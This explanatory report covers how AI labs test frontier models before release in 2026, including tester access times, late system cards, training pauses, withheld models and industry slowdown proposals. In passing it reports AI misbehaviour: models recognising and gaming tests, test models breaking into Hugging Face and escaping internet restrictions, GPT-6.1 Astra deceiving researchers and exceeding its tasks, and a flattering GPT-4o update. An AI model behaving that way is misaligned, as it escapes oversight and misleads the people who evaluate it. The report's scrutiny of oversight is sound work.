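In July 2026 some testers again said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not say how many testers said this or which labs they meant. Many labs publish no testing times, so the worst cases may be missing from the table.

A claim that labs have cut testing time by 40% to 60% circulates online, but it has no known primary source and isn't reliable evidence. The percentage change varies widely depending on which published figures are compared. Testing time fell by about 92% between GPT-4 (six months) and o3 (15 days), while METR had three and a half times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview.

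A better standard is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the models in the table since o1-preview, only GPT-5 might have been tested for that long, because METR first received a version four weeks before launch.

Other labs report longer access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them for the longest continuous period they had given an outside tester before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. But xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot tell what they did with the time. The institute found no mention of such tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

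A lab can give outside testers more time without delaying a launch by giving them access earlier. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, long enough for 20 business days of outside tests on an early version. Testers would then have to check whether their findings still held for the final version. Short testing periods may therefore result from secrecy or poor planning as well as from a rushed launch date.

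### What testers can examine

There is firmer evidence that outside tests are narrow. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5 in June, it used what it called a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software problems. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success.

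For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This gave METR far more data than it could have collected in ten days, but less of it was independent. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

The clearest case of too little time keeping testers from a conclusion involves Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and launched the model anyway.

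Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how many requests they can send. Such a cap can weaken testing as much as a short deadline can. For example, if a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, testers who can run 1,000 sessions have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while those who can run 30,000 have about a 95% chance.

Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running a model on it. That is a small sum for a frontier lab but a large one for many independent testers. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 without pay.

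Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these limits to labs giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who demands another two weeks risks getting no access to the next model. This lets labs keep tests short and cheap even when no rival is about to launch.

### Late and missing reports

Several labs have released models before publishing their safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a later 17-page card for the Gemini 2.5 series had half a page on outside evaluations. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the series became generally available. The institute also found that another developer's 22-page technical report did not cover safety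 evaluations. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 with a system card on 5 February 2026. It also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage. The first version METR (2026) reviewed is dated 11 February, and METR published its review on 12 March, after customers had been using the model for five weeks.

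When a lab publishes its safety report late, outsiders cannot question the results while the lab could still easily change its plans. The lab may not have tested late, since staff may have finished the tests and still been writing them up. Even reports that appear on time can be incomplete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers need its approval to publish findings from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into system cards.

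Not all of this evidence points to declining standards. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was 186 pages long, and its system card for Mythos Preview was even longer. Critics can find more faults in a lab that publishes this much than in one that publishes nothing.

### Launching despite a bad result

Labs have often released models after worrying test results, but usually with added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 when tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI also added safeguards when it released Astra, which had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

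Safety frameworks are meant to work this way, so such launches are not evidence of a failure. But the lab also decides whether the new safeguards are good enough, and it does so when a finished model is ready to sell. Test results have slowed labs too. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August in response to test results.

In 2024 OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run its tests. Windows Central quoted a source as saying, "We basically failed at the process". The story relies on unnamed sources and does not show that the tests found anything alarming. But a lab that has already set a launch date has more reason to interpret a doubtful result generously.

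The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a better-documented case of a lab overriding a warning. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because it did well on standard tests and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. None of the tests that could block a release measured flattery, and the company gave users' approval more weight than the experts' unease. Its safety framework did not cover this behaviour, so OpenAI did not ignore a threshold in it.

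### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

A lab can follow its procedures and still have weak grounds for calling a model safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers used only the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

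Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

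If Anthropic rates a model's risk as low because the model can't do much damage, it needs a new argument for a successor that can. It is also getting harder to show what a model can't do. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating on known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers.

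METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show this (METR, 2026). In November, with much better access, METR reviewed the subject again and agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

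On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report). This improved access is evidence against a general decline in outside scrutiny. But Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Competition can therefore reduce what the public learns even when testers learn more.

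None of these reviews shows that Anthropic's evidence was weak because the company was in a hurry. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A lab with a year to spare would face the same problem, though it could use some of that time to improve its monitoring.

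### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%. With practical precautions, they put it at between 5% and 10%.

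Saeri and colleagues stress that these numbers measure what experts believe, not how often racing causes harm. The 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, which could be precise and still be wrong. The study also defined competitive dynamics as a race, including one between states, that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were rating how bad that effect would be, not testing whether competition shortens or weakens a lab's tests.

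The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review that drew on more than 100 experts. In it, Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This difficulty comes from the models' behaviour and would exist even if labs were under no pressure to launch.

### Explanations other than haste

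Automation can explain some of the reduction in testing time. A lab can run thousands of automated test sessions at once, and may finish in a day what once took a team weeks. Automation helps less with open-ended work, such as inventing a new kind of attack or finding out whether a novice can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities, almost nine times as long as a one-week test would allow.

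Many launches are also small updates. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable in five months. Testers who know one version well can concentrate on what has changed in the next. UK AISI suggests testing when risk is likely to rise, such as when a model in training beats the previous best or when a developer connects it to new tools. By that standard, a minor version may need only a few days of testing. This reasoning does not justify narrow tests of Mythos 5, which solved problems in METR's tests that no public model had solved before.

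Extra testing time is less valuable when models recognise tests. In the earlier example, 30,000 sessions gave testers a 95% chance of seeing a rare dangerous act. If the model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in all of those, the chance would fall to about 26%, and the testers would need 300,000 sessions to restore it. If it did this in every test, no number of sessions would help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. When models recognise tests, researchers need different methods, such as making tests more realistic or examining a model's internal activity, and a launch schedule may not allow time to develop them.

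The direct evidence that competition shortened tests comes from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, who were in a position to know but could see only part of OpenAI. Their account fits the experimental finding that people take more risks after a rival does. But METR's time with OpenAI's models increased between late 2024 and August 2025, while competition was intense. To determine whether competition shortened tests, an investigator would need each lab's original test plan, the tests it dropped and the dates on which it learned of a rival's launch.

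Some testers want to separate safety assessments from launches. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing each model just before its public release. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, to assess the risk from AI agents the companies used internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should begin during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside the lab can use it. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, which showed that safety testing can be dangerous. Earlier tests would therefore need stronger containment as well as more time.

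## What happens when a lab holds a model back?

If tests reveal a danger that safeguards can't fix, a lab can still postpone the model, drop it, or keep it for its own staff. It can also pause training, which delays later models but leaves the current ones on sale. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI did all of these in 2026, usually for a few weeks at a time.

### Cases of restraint

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly because it feared that a launch would set off a race. The race began when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back therefore delayed the race by a few months at most. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead in consumer chatbots, though nobody knows whether Claude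 would have become as popular as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff first halted frontier models in research clusters wherever a model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while researchers used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave well.

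OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and slowed the model's release. Astra still went on sale on 3 September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had published no earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the precautions delayed the release.

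The second pause began after an incident on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI had announced tighter controls. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that a model under test, which should have had no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether while it closed the gap. It says the pause ended on 1 October. The first pause had given engineers time to improve security, but they missed a weakness that the next model under test found.

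Neither pause took a product off the market. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the first days of the second pause.

The clearest case of a lab dropping a product came a week later, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms that the company held the upgrade back because it "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6 Astra itself stayed on sale, although some reports described OpenAI as scrapping its "Astra rollout". OpenAI had planned to launch the upgrade in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. The upgrade was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions that nobody had asked for. Kobie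 (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, gives the company's stated reason as the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks, a fault that matters more in a model that people leave to work alone.

Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is a weak example of restraint because the company did not cite danger as the reason for holding it back. In its August risk report, Anthropic said the internal model showed a "noticeable improvement" on many tasks and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

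| Case | What the lab held back | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | The model, from everyone outside | About a year | Safety research and fear of a race | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Probably an early lead in consumer chatbots |
| OpenAI's first pause, July and August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before Astra | "Great cost and delays" to research, with no figure |
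| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model under test reached the internet | Anthropic considered a launch to counter Astra | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A product due in October | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | The model exceeded its tasks | Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | No visible loss of business spending in October |
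| Model 2, August 2026 | Outside access only | No release planned | Routine research | OpenAI launched Astra | None that outsiders can see |

No rival publicly matched any of these delays at the time. Anthropic later said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, but it did not say when, or whether OpenAI's example influenced the decision.

### What the delays cost

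OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October. In the earlier example, a new model brought in an extra $500 million a month in gross profit. At that rate, the delay would have cost OpenAI about $280 million to $780 million, which is less than a week of its operating losses in the third quarter.

The actual cost may have been smaller at first. In Ramp's figures, business spending on OpenAI kept growing in October and fell only in November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. A stronger Astra already on the market might have limited that fall. A lab loses little revenue from holding a model back until a competitor has a better model to sell, and it rarely knows when that will happen.

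OpenAI also had fewer chips than it needed. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that is already turning customers away loses less by postponing another model.

The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company still had always-on agents called dots to announce there, which it had built on the existing Astra. It was also in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026). OpenAI later lowered its target valuation to $1.25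 trillion, but the dropped model was probably not the main reason, because AI shares had fallen sharply in the meantime.

Some of the expense continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a team with this overhead can do about 17% less work. eWeek reported that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, so the company has to accept lower margins or slower research.

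These sums are modest for companies of this size. But every delay in 2026 for a stated safety reason was much shorter than six months, so the sums don't show that a lab could afford to wait that long. Even Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview lasted two months before a successor went on general sale.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Lab leaders spent much of the year arguing that companies should slow down together. Anthropic made the first call on 4 June, asking for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and offering to join one if its frontier competitors verifiably paused too. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight, according to Axios.

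Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that progress "will still seem fast". He had long favoured careful development within a commercial race, but changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken.

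In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs compare their models and set shared safety standards based on how well each model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would not go past an agreed level until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who must agree | How anyone would check |
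|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Frontier development, during a pause | Frontier developers worldwide | Some form of verification, which Anthropic makes a condition |
| Amodei's essays, September and November | The speed at which labs improve models | Legislators, so that the rules bind the whole industry | Outside evaluators working inside the labs |
| Pachocki's limits, November | How far the first stage of training may go before monitoring catches up | Rival labs | Each lab would measure its own model |

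As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. OpenAI has been more willing to stop alone, though it did so for less than two weeks in September. Altman also told staff that month that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, but conceded that agreement could be difficult.

Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can benefit from rules that make it harder for rivals to overtake it, although a pause that binds everyone would also stop the leader from extending its lead.

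Competition law is another obstacle to a private agreement. If rivals agree to pause, customers get fewer or weaker products, so a regulator could treat the deal as an illegal restriction on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage labs from cooperating. Felstead wants Congress or regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful, including an agreement to pause when models cross a safety threshold. Amodei's route avoids most of this difficulty because a lab that obeys a law hasn't made a deal with its competitors.

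### Would Pachocki's limit work?

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. Researchers start with the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign to get the model's loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. A lower loss means better predictions.

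GPT-3.5's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next fragment of text, was about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of about 37%. When the loss reached 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

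The measure has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks because loss falls fairly smoothly as labs train larger models, so a lab can see a limit approaching. Publishing the measure shows competitors how far the company has come, but Pachocki thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and raising two objections. The first is that each lab tests its models on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so two equally good models could get different scores. An independent organisation could solve this by testing every lab's models on the same secret set of texts. But Pachocki didn't name an outside verifier in his essay, and neither did Altman and Brockman in the one they published on 30 November.

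Kaplan's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so they would count as equal under Pachocki's measure, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Labs would need a second limit on later training, perhaps on how much computing it uses. They could instead limit scores on tests of the finished model, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

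All three proposals restrict development rather than release, so they would also apply to a lab that sold nothing. They could still make it easier to postpone a launch. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost twenty times as much when a rival was about to catch up as when no rival was close. A lab that knew no competitor could train a stronger model would have less reason to hurry. But a ceiling gives slower rivals time to reach the same level, and a lab that expected them soon would still want to sell first.

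### Keeping the strongest models inside

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said both companies have models that are far more powerful than anything on sale and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, others want the companies to stop training new models, and others would keep future frontier models for internal use only.

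OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. Mills also heard from employees who feared that executives would put profit first. None of these accounts identifies a model or test result, so outsiders can't judge how well founded the fears are.

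The best reason to keep a model internal is that outsiders can't misuse it or train a rival on its answers. Suppose releasing a model would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster through misuse, and internal use adds one. Keeping the model internal would lower the total from three points to one. It would be less safe than release only if secrecy more than tripled the risk from internal use.

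Holding a model back could make internal use somewhat more dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so keeping a model from customers doesn't prevent that kind of accident. Outsiders also find faults that staff miss. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and nobody outside Anthropic could have tried if the company hadn't released it.

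Some of the rules are also narrower for internal models. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover OpenAI's released models, but cover internal ones only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. OpenAI fills part of this gap with the safeguards it requires for Critical models during development and with its newer reviews before staff use a model. A lab can also let outside evaluators examine an internal model, as Anthropic does with METR. Their work can replace some public scrutiny if the lab lets them publish their findings.

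Keeping models in-house would also concentrate their benefits. Mills reports that the Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased research version of Claude. Other mathematicians could check the result, but they could not use the model on their own problems. Mills also describes a suggestion that labs keep a model in-house and sell products built on it, for example in science or business. This would spread more of the benefit and make copying harder, but the lab would decide which problems were worth solving and might end up competing with its own customers.

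### Could holding models back speed up AI research?

Anthropic already relies on Claude to build its successors. Mowshowitz identifies recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core business plan in the company's prospectus, which warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that, according to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

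Research has not sped up 45-fold, because writing code is only part of research and models produce code that people would not have bothered to write. A better guide is Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

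Most of this acceleration would happen whether or not Anthropic sold the model, since staff can use it either way. Withholding it would add a smaller speedup by freeing chips. Customers use about a quarter of Anthropic's computing, so moving all of that to research would give research a third more. On Gan's assumption that doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing, research would go about 15% faster. The gain would be smaller for a lab that still sold its older models, because those need chips too.

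Rivals would slow down if they could no longer use the model for their own research or learn from its answers. The whole industry might advance more slowly while the leading lab pulled further ahead. Whether that is safer depends on how careful the leader is, and outsiders would know less about its caution than they do now.

Restricting outside access makes sense when a lab withholds a model because it might help attackers. If the lab withholds it because staff can't control it, using it on the company's own code and research leaves the main danger in place. The lab should then restrict internal use too, or stop the training that produced the problem, as OpenAI temporarily did.

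### The case for gradual release

The main argument against holding strong models back is that society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one. OpenAI calls gradual release "iterative deployment" and lists it among the foundations of its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). Altman argued in February 2023 that if powerful AI arrives gradually, people can experience its benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and governments have time to write rules.

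The lab also learns from gradual release. For example, OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery in its 2025 update to GPT-4o, but users quickly noticed it. It is much better to find such a fault in a modest upgrade than in a model several generations stronger.

Holding models back makes each release a bigger jump unless development slows too. The best public models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If a lab kept up with this pace and launched every three months, each release would improve by about 3.5 points. If it launched once a year, people would have to adjust to all 14 points at once. Between launches, legislators would be writing rules for models that the labs had already surpassed.

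But small steps don't help much if they come too quickly. Anthropic launched three versions of Fable in five months, and a hospital or a legislature may need longer than that to respond to one. Releases can also speed up development, as ChatGPT's did by attracting rivals and investors. Altman now accepts that gradual release may not be enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said developers may have to pace AI itself to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new abilities.

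Gradual release also works only when mistakes are small enough to learn from. It suits faults such as a model flattering its users, and it can work for cyberattacks if defenders get the model first and have time to fix their software. It is much less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one attack could kill a great many people, and people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated. A lab can still release such a model if it can reliably block that ability.
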